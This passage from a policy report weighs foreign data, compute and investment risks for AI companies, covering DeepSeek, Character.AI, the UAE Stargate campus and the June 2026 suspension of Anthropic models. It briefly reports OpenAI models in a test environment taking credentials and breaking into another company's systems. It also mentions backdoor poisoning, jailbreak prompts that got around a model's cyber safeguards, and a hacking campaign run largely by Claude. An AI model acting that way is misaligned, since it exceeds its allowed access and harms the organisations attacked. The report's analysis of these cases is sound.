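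DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April 2025. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the regulator's recommendations, which included deleting the data it had transferred, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial. DeepSeek also added a setting that lets users keep their prompts out of training.

European cases had produced less by early 2026.

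| Authority | Main concern | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, privacy | Undisclosed transfers, including prompts | Concluded in November 2025; inspections at least twice a year |
| Italy, privacy | Storage in China, poor information for users | Ban still in force in January 2026 |
| Italy, competition | Weak warnings about inaccurate answers | Closed in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised changes |
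| Berlin, privacy | Data sent to China | Apple and Google had kept the app in their German stores in January 2026 |
| Greece, privacy | No legal representative in the EU | This part closed in May 2025, after DeepSeek appointed one |
| Ireland, privacy | Request for information | No published outcome by January 2026 |

The date for South Korea comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026) covers the closing of the Italian competition case, which some readers could mistake for the end of the privacy ban.

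Christakis and Raj think the Berlin regulator may have relied on the wrong part of EU law. The rules on transfers abroad apply when one organisation passes data to another. A Berliner who types a question into DeepSeek sends it to China directly, and under official EU guidance the transfer rules do not cover that. DeepSeek would still have other duties, including keeping the data secure, which was one of the Italian regulator's grounds.

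DeepSeek's current policy, dated 22 December 2025, is more open. It states that DeepSeek stores user data in China and uses it to train its models, but it gives Europeans no clear way to opt out of training. Better disclosure helps users decide what to type, but it doesn't reduce the Chinese government's power over the company.

### China's worry about its own users' data

In September 2026 China's internet regulator began asking whether the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had let their users' data reach Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of passing customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to improve their own models.

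*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 23 million exchanges from Moonshot and more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek; DeepSeek's came within 14 days in July. In one ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 fraudulent accounts. ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) reports that some of the requests came from real users who did not know where their questions were going, and that some of these users' questions concerned military sites. Regulators had questioned staff at both companies by late September but had not decided on any penalty.

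If Anthropic's account is right, Chinese users sent sensitive questions to an American company that owned no part of the service they were using. Anthropic did not ask for the data, but its investigators could see enough of it to describe examples. A reviewer therefore needs to know both which company offers the app and which company's model answers the questions.

### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

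Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The Record reported that Kentucky's attorney general accused the company of inducing users to reveal "their most private thoughts and emotions". Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users.

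Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform and user data up for auction. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a statement by California's attorney general that the data linked each conversation to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

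The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). American bankruptcy law can allow a sale of user data despite a privacy policy, generally after an independent ombudsman has advised the court. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

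That is about $1.70 for each remaining American account, including the platform itself. No foreign government is known to have bid. But the only bidder disclosed before the auction was a company formed a day before Character.AI picked it, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). A reviewer would have had very little time to find out who was behind the company. CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of such a business, but an auction may be over before anyone has traced the buyer's money.

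### Could an adversary get the same data elsewhere?

The Supreme Court deferred to the government when TikTok argued that China had better ways to gather intelligence. A reviewer should still take the argument seriously, because restricting ownership has drawbacks and may achieve little if the data is on sale elsewhere.

China can get much of this data without owning the company that collects it. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data on individual American service members from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. Hackers whom American officials linked to China also stole background-check records on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, in a breach discovered in 2015. The Justice Department's data rule now bars bulk sales to Chinese buyers, although a buyer can conceal its identity by using an intermediary.

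Conversations with AI assistants are harder to buy than location records, but there is a market for them. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that browser extensions with more than eight million users had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants and passing them to a data broker.

Supporters of ownership restrictions reply that a parent company gives an adversary more data, newer data and the power to demand it. The argument about quantity is weak for the kind of data TikTok holds, because brokers have records on most American adults. It is stronger for AI assistants, because no broker is known to have anything close to ChatGPT's full archive. An owner can keep getting new data, while a thief may lose access once the company notices the break-in, but brokers can also sell regular updates.

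Legal compulsion is the main advantage that control of the parent company gives a government over buying or stealing data. The government can choose one person and demand everything that person typed yesterday, without leaving a purchase record or breaking into anything, and the parent's staff may be forbidden to talk about it. ByteDance's auditors searched for particular journalists in much this way, though on their own company's behalf. A data broker would be unlikely to have the right records when they were needed, and would know about the request.

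The objection is much more persuasive when the foreign owner is a minority shareholder. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would have cost about $48 billion in May 2026 and would not have included any user conversations. An intelligence service could have bid for Character.AI's archive with less than a thousandth of that amount. User data is therefore a poor reason to force a state fund to sell if it holds only shares.

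### What to ask the company

The reviewer should put the questions below to the company and ask for documents or system records with each answer.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Answer that signals trouble |
|---|---|---|
| What does the investor receive besides shares? | Ordinary financial reports, with every side agreement attached | Usage data, joint research, or agreements the company will not show |
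| Who can open users' conversations, and from which countries? | A short list of roles, with approvals and access logs | "Authorised staff", with no number |
| Do the investor's staff or affiliates have accounts on the company's systems? | No, and the logs agree | Yes, for "support" or "service improvement" |
| Which outside companies receive prompts, and whose model answers them? | Names, purposes and exactly what each company gets | General categories, or whole prompts going to an affiliate of the investor |
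| How long do deleted conversations, memories and copied emails survive? | A fixed period that an outsider has tested | "As long as necessary" |
| Which governments can demand the data, and how often have they done so? | The relevant laws and a published count | A promise that the investor would refuse |
| Who gets the data if the company fails? | A binding limit on buyers, or deletion | Any successor, or a lender with a claim on it |

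A company can sincerely give a regulator wrong information about where it stores user data. TikTok told Ireland's privacy regulator that it did not store European users' data in China, then disclosed in April 2025 that it had found some there. The regulator fined it €530 million and ordered it to suspend transfers to China. The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reports that an Irish court upheld the finding of liability in June 2026 but overturned the suspension on procedural grounds. Both that article and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported that the regulator was then reconsidering the suspension.

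The reviewer can check some answers directly. For example, the reviewer can open an ordinary account, type in a distinctive invented story and ask the company to produce every copy, including those its suppliers hold. The reviewer then deletes the conversation, waits until the promised deletion period has passed and asks the company to search again. The reviewer can also pick a random week from the access logs and ask the company to explain each time someone abroad opened a conversation.

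## Judging the risk to computing power and model weights

To answer users' questions, an AI company loads a complete copy of its model's weights into the memory of chips in a data centre. A company that serves customers from data centres in five countries therefore keeps copies of its most valuable asset in all five. Whoever runs one of those data centres can interrupt the service, and a skilled intruder might steal the weights.

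Computing power also matters even without theft. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and serving it to hundreds of millions of people can take more chips still. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A very large data-centre campus in any other country gives that country some say in which companies can train and sell the strongest models.

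### What each kind of tie allows

A foreign party can own shares in the AI company, own the data centre, supply the data centre's equipment or govern the territory where the data centre is located. These roles give the foreign party very different powers.

| Tie | What the foreign party can see | What it can stop | What it can seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the AI company | Investor reports, and anything else its contract allows | Its own future investment, or more if it has a veto | Nothing |
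| Ownership of the data centre | Power use, deliveries, visitors | Electricity, cooling, entry, renewal of the lease | The building, and the chips if it owns them |
| Supply of equipment | Whatever passes through a device it can reach remotely | Repairs and updates, and perhaps the device itself | Usually nothing |
| Hosting on foreign soil | Whatever its law can compel people on the site to reveal | Power, permits, visas, removal of hardware | Everything on the site |

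The owner of a data centre often provides only the building, power and cooling, while the tenant installs its own chips in locked racks and keeps the encryption keys. Such an owner can probably tell from the electricity meter when a tenant is training a large model, but it cannot read the weights. If the owner also supplies the chips and the software that manages them, its staff have much closer access to the model. A reviewer should find out which arrangement applies before considering who owns the building.

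A host government can give orders to a data center's landlord, its power company and any staff who live in the country, or it can send soldiers to seize the machines. Seizure would give it the chips but not necessarily the model, because chips lose what is in their memory when the power goes off and a careful company encrypts its stored copies. The government would get usable weights only if it could also get the encryption keys.

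### Equipment and the companies that maintain it

The machinery around the chips gets less attention than the chips. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, warns that attackers can use malware on cooling systems and building-management software as well as on servers. In October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw away stock. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so an attacker who took control of a data centre's cooling in the same way could force the centre to shut down.

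Foreign suppliers and contractors can pose a risk even to an American-owned data centre on American soil. WilmerHale advises developers to establish where each power, cooling, control and network system was made, who writes its software and who updates it. The last question is easy to neglect. A contractor abroad may log in every month to service a cooling unit that came from a trusted factory.

The Commerce Department can already act against risky technology from adversary countries, but as of June 2026 it had not finalised any supply-chain rule written for data centres, according to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026). Reviewers therefore have to address equipment through the conditions they attach to a particular deal, and most data centres never go through such a review.

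### The UAE campus

The largest test of foreign hosting is in Abu Dhabi, where Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt campus in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, the Emirati AI group that helped found MGX, would build the campus and run it with American companies. The capacity would go to large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

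The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42 is building it, and the partners' 2025 announcement named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) notes that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who chairs MGX. So one official oversees both MGX, an OpenAI shareholder, and the company building a cluster to house OpenAI's models. A reviewer who examined the shares and the campus separately would miss how much risk they pose together.

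The number of chips can be estimated from the power supply. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other loads add perhaps 10 to 30 per cent, which brings the total to between 2.1 and 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 megawatts could power 80,000 to 95,000 chips.

| Stage | Power | Rough number of GB300 chips | Position in early December 2026 |
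|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 80,000 to 95,000 | Built, not yet in service |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 400,000 to 475,000 | Under construction |
| Whole campus as announced | 5 GW | 2.0 to 2.4 million | Plan under revision |

If the 200 megawatts covers only the computers, not the cooling, the first stage could hold slightly over 100,000 chips. Later chips tend to use more power each, so the finished campus may have fewer chips than the table suggests but more computing power.

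*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the campus's first two buildings were complete. They were just entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nobody had announced any operating capacity. The partners had promised the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year, about three weeks later.

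### The export terms

The campus depends on American chips, and the United States has steadily relaxed its conditions for supplying them. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). By the conversion above, 35,000 chips need 74 to 88 megawatts, less than half of what the first two buildings can supply.

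That limit lasted about eight months. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that otherwise consists of NATO members and other allies. The UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced AI chips. Those companies include G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as well as OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI when they operate in the country, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). MGX still needs a licence, but the department said it would "favorably review" applications to send it chips.

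Approval is specific to each company. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati commercial companies on the list, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the government gives notice otherwise. The department finalised another AI export rule in November (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026), so exporters should check the July terms against it.

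A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new arrangement would end debate within the administration over whether to supply companies like G42. That is a loss for reviewers, because each licence application had given officials a reason to ask who was using the chips already delivered.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected for another reason, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump's family. MGX had also used that company's digital dollar for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). These business ties make the department's favourable judgement of MGX weaker evidence that the fund is safe than it would be if the officials' superiors had no such ties, although none of this proves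 that the ties influenced the export rule.

### What G42 and the UAE promised about China

American officials have worried for years that chips sold to G42 might serve Chinese customers. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later he said it had sold all its Chinese investments, including shares in ByteDance. Microsoft then announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and the US later approved exports of advanced AI chips to the company (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*).

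The Emirati government went further in 2025, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American chips, The Straits Times reported. It also promised to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of chips, or of access to them, to buyers Washington has not approved.

Some of these promises are easier to check than others. An inspector can search a data centre for Chinese equipment and compare the chips' serial numbers with the delivery records. For the share sales, the reviewer should ask who bought the shares, because a sale to another fund under the same chairman would change little. Promises about customers are the hardest to check, because a Chinese company could rent computing time through a subsidiary or a reseller without any chips leaving the building.

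American export rules only partly cover access to advanced chips. Guidance from May 2026, summarised on Mondaq, confirms that exporters need a licence to send these chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if the recipient is in the UAE. The rules on renting chips remotely are less clear because, according to PYMNTS, regulators and Congress were still considering in mid-2026 whether remote access should count as an export.

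"AI ties" is also a loose term. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a model they had built on Qwen, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to use. Downloading the weights gives Alibaba no access to G42's computers, so K2 Think may well be consistent with the promise. But a reviewer who relies on the promise should get a written definition of "AI ties" that says whether the term covers Chinese models, staff and research partners.

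### Iranian strikes on data centres

The physical danger to Stargate UAE became clear before the campus opened. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The video included a map of the campus's location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

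Emirati officials are now likely to spread later phases across the country instead of building everything on one site, according to sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. The officials are also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

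For a foreign reviewer, hosting abroad carries a risk that does not depend on Emirati intentions. OpenAI could lose the site to a neighbour's missiles even if the UAE kept every promise it has made. Spreading the hardware across more sites would make it harder to destroy everything at once, but it would also mean more buildings to guard and more places where someone could get access to a copy of the weights.

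### MGX in American data centres

Emirati money also pays for compute inside the United States. Stargate's partners announced in January 2025 that MGX was one of the project's four initial equity investors, alongside SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. In October 2025 a group that included MGX, the asset manager BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, a developer with about 50 sites in the Americas, in a deal that valued Aligned at around $40 billion. MGX has not published its percentage stake in Stargate or Aligned.

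An American site removes most of the risks of hosting on foreign soil. Abu Dhabi cannot send police to Texas or switch off the local grid, and an American court could stop a landlord from evicting a tenant out of spite. Ownership can still bring influence, such as a say in which tenants get new buildings first. MGX has little of this influence if it is a passive partner, but if it has a veto over leases or budgets, it could favour one AI company over another, and it owns shares in several that compete. The size of MGX's stake matters less here than the partnership agreement, which a reviewer should ask to see.

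### Protecting weights from a state

Weights are files, so their size affects how easily someone could take them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them out of a building in a little over six hours.

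Companies can make this much slower. A chatbot's answers are mostly text and use little bandwidth, so a company can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines holding the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same file would take 26 days to transfer, and someone might notice. Companies can also keep fewer copies, require two people to approve access, and use chips that keep the weights encrypted until they are needed for a calculation.

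These measures work well against criminals but less well against a determined state. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and set out five levels of security. The top level was meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers judged that level unattainable at the time and said reaching it would require help from government security agencies.

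A foreign site makes most of the measures harder to apply. The company relies on local staff whom it may be unable to vet, and the host state can get people into the building under many pretexts. The simplest precaution is to keep the strongest models at home and serve older ones from abroad, although foreign customers would then get a worse service. The security conditions on G42's chips may require OpenAI to do this, but the US government had not published them by January 2026, when the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discussed making them public.

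Attackers could sabotage a model as well as steal its weights. IAPS (2025), a think tank, told the US government that data poisoning and trojans were also key threats. In both, an attacker alters what the model learns or how it behaves, perhaps so that it writes insecure code when a certain phrase appears. Unlike a thief, who only needs to read the weights once, a saboteur has to change them without anyone noticing. Companies can guard against changes in storage by comparing the copy at a foreign site with a verified original.

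Security within the companies is also imperfect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI thought was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation more than the models. The incident did not involve a foreign state. However, a company that misjudges which of its systems are isolated may also misjudge what an intelligence service can reach.

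Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that these companies are important enough that Washington should treat their security as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. This makes economic sense, because a company bears the full expense of stronger security and the slower research that comes with it, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. But government help brings government access, and foreign customers may trust an American model less if American agencies help run the facility that houses it.

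### Theft and insiders compared with shares

The best-documented case of AI secrets leaving an American company involved an employee. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. For a time, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide that he was in China. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files did not include model weights, but Ding was able to take the files as an employee, without needing shares in Google or a board seat.

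Outsiders have many other ways to get the technology. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Beijing appears to regard hacking as one tool among many for getting American technology, alongside buying data and collecting it in transit. Hacking is also coming to require less human work. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations using Claude, which did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's answers did not have to break in, since they could get answers by sending it questions.

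Compared with these methods, buying a minority stake is slow, expensive and conspicuous, and the shares alone don't give the buyer access to the weights. On the evidence so far, theft and insiders threaten the weights more than share ownership does, so a government with limited security staff should assign most of them to those two threats. The exception is a stake that comes with seconded engineers or a contract to host the model.

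How to deal with insiders is more contentious. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues for checks based on individual risk, so that American labs can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. Excluding people by nationality would be simpler to administer, but it would lose many innocent researchers and miss any American whom a foreign service had bribed. Nationality can also be an impractical test. The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models covered foreigners inside the United States too, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide because it could not quickly separate its users by nationality.

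The value of stolen weights also depends on what the thief could get for free. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written after DeepSeek's rise, cites estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind. Stealing a model would save about that much time, or more if the company had not yet released it. In July 2026, British and American government testers measured part of the gap with a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's developer planned to publish its weights, so a spy who stole a closed model would gain only its advantage over Kimi K3, and that gain shrinks as open models improve. Even a few months' lead could still be very valuable to a military hacking unit.

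### The case for hosting abroad

Supporters of the UAE campus think refusing it would be riskier than approving it. They argue that Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that a country running American chips, cloud software and models will find it hard to switch away from them. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* proposes making American AI and compute the default in important foreign markets, under strong security standards. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes a similar case and welcomes federal programmes to finance such exports. The Middle East Institute adds that the United States needs overseas partnerships to obtain more total compute than China, since power and building sites at home are limited.

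The UAE's record gives this view some support. G42 promised to remove Chinese hardware and said it had sold its Chinese shares before Microsoft invested, and the government accepted limits on its dealings with China in order to get chips. Both probably did so because they had something to gain from Washington. Even after the chips are delivered, the UAE needs American companies for repairs, software and each new generation of chips, so a government that seized the campus would own equipment that was soon out of date.

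The claim that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China is weaker. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for use in China. The full campus would need roughly ten times as many of Nvidia's more powerful chips. Chinese production may have risen since, but in 2025 the UAE's realistic alternative was probably to build a much smaller campus. Washington could therefore have asked for more than it did, including public security conditions and regular inspection.

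K2 Think shows another gap in the argument. A data centre that uses American hardware instead of Chinese chips can still run Chinese models. If the aim is for partners to use American models too, those models have to be better or easier to obtain than free Chinese ones. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June did not help the reputation of American models.

The United States will have its best opportunity to test the UAE's assurances when G42's approval expires in April 2027. The first buildings should have tenants by then, and the Commerce Department could make renewal conditional on an inspection of the chips, a list of everyone who has rented them and a list of the models whose weights are on the site.

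## Judging dependence on foreign money and foreign-controlled models

A foreign party can do harm by cutting off something it supplies, such as the money for next year's chips or the model a hospital uses to write its letters, even if it takes no data or weights. Reliance on a foreign party is strategic dependence if nobody else can quickly replace what it supplies.

A reviewer can judge dependence by asking how much the foreign party supplies, how long a replacement would take, and whether the supplier has reason to withhold it. Each answer means little without the others. A company that gets half its money from one fund is in little danger if other investors are ready to replace that fund. A supplier of one small part can stop a whole factory if nobody else makes that part. Motive is the hardest to judge because it can change with an election or a war, and because a supplier may cut off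 a customer for reasons unrelated to the customer.

### A company that relies on foreign capital

Anthropic raised $108 billion in three private rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, with state funds from Qatar, Singapore and the UAE taking part. The funds have not said how much they invested, but the reported gain of about $20 billion by the UAE's MGX allows a rough estimate of its share. By 19 November, after allowing for newly issued shares, Anthropic's share price had roughly quadrupled since the February round and risen by about three-quarters since the May round. MGX would have paid between $6 billion and $7 billion if it had bought everything in February, or about $27 billion if it had bought everything in May. It probably paid an amount in between, not counting the shares it bought in the November listing.

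In its November 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Even the highest estimate of MGX's investment would cover only 3 per cent of that. The three private rounds together, including money from American investors, would cover 12 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski put all private AI investment in the United States in 2025 at $285.9 billion, and Anthropic's commitments are more than three times that. The company will have to pay for most of them from sales and borrowing.

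A company's risk of failure depends more on the bills due soon than on the total it owes, because it fails when it cannot pay the next one. Before the listing, losing an investment as large as MGX's may have been could have left a shortfall equal to more than a third of the $70.7 billion due in the coming year. The listing raised enough to pay those bills without money from any state fund.

Replacing an investor has also become easier, since a listed company can sell new shares to almost anyone. OpenAI is more exposed to losing a foreign investor because it is still private and MGX co-led its last round. Chinese developers have fewer alternatives than listed companies or OpenAI because the American and Chinese governments both restrict their access to American capital.

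A fund that has gained $20 billion on its shares would lose some of that gain by damaging the company. It also cannot take back the money it invested and can only sell its shares to someone else. A state might still accept a loss for the sake of its foreign policy, so the fund's commercial interest is a reason for only some confidence.

### What a threat to withhold money could buy

A fund has the most influence in the weeks before a funding round closes. Suppose a state fund had threatened to leave Anthropic's May round, and Anthropic could have replaced the money only by cutting its share price by a tenth. The company's value before the new money would have dropped from $900 billion to $810 billion, so the new investors' $65 billion would have bought 7.4 per cent of the company instead of 6.7 per cent. That would have cost the existing owners about $7 billion, which is roughly the most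 they would have paid to keep the fund in the round.

For its seven billion dollars, the fund might get a data centre in its home country, a local research office or early access to a model. It would not get the model's weights, because a company worth nearly a trillion dollars would be risking its main asset and its relations with Washington to keep an investment worth less than 1 per cent of its value.

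The favours to worry about are those that would barely harm the company. A developer might relax its rules on surveillance for one government, or keep quiet about that government's misuse of its model, and other people would bear most of the harm. The company might do such a favour without being threatened. Anthropic once ruled out Gulf money on moral and security grounds, then changed its mind because it wanted the money. No evidence has emerged that any fund pressed it to do so.

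A slump would strengthen the state funds' position. Woodward and Rogoyski call the frontier developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings and they rely on market confidence. If that confidence collapsed, private investors would probably pull out together, and patient state funds with hundreds of billions of dollars might be among the few still willing to invest. A reviewer should ask how a company would pay its bills in a bad year and who would still lend to it.

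### How the June 2026 shutdown unfolded

Countries that rely on foreign AI faced their first serious interruption in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to the researchers' report.

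According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

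The software developer Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, less than five hours after the directive arrived, it got an error message saying to use Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 and all of Anthropic's other older models kept working.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. Some businesses had built Fable 5 into automated work, which stopped mid-task.

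| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June, late evening | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June to 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing on foreign partners |

A second letter partially restored access on 26 June by exempting approved partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

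Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to steps that included looking for security risks itself, reporting malicious activity and working with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### Was the order justified?

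The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That article describes a more alarming discovery, in which Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed those abilities. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

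Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the claim is specific, and government testers could easily have checked it. If the claim is right, the order denied foreigners something they could also get from a Chinese model.

The full reasons may never become public. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Such a fear would explain the haste better than the Amazon report does, but not why Canadians and Germans had to lose access as well.

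The order's legal basis was also new. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but the court may have little to decide now that the controls have been lifted.

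### How allies and senators reacted

Europe reacted immediately, and the next day Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) had "wake-up call" in its headline. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that leaders in Europe and Canada were expressing alarm by 17 June. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

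European officials then asked for a promise that it would not happen again. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes a visit to Washington by Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, to sign an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, and he went home without it. The G7 countries also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but by October the United States had only tightened its controls on frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that month that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models, and that outsiders could not tell whether the framework allowed developers to share those models with foreign governments.

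Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 4 August (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns but objected to secret standards and case-by-case decisions. They warned that customers would protect themselves by adopting Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese developer under American trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The senators asked for answers within 30 days on nine points, including the legal authority for the order and how allied users would keep their access.

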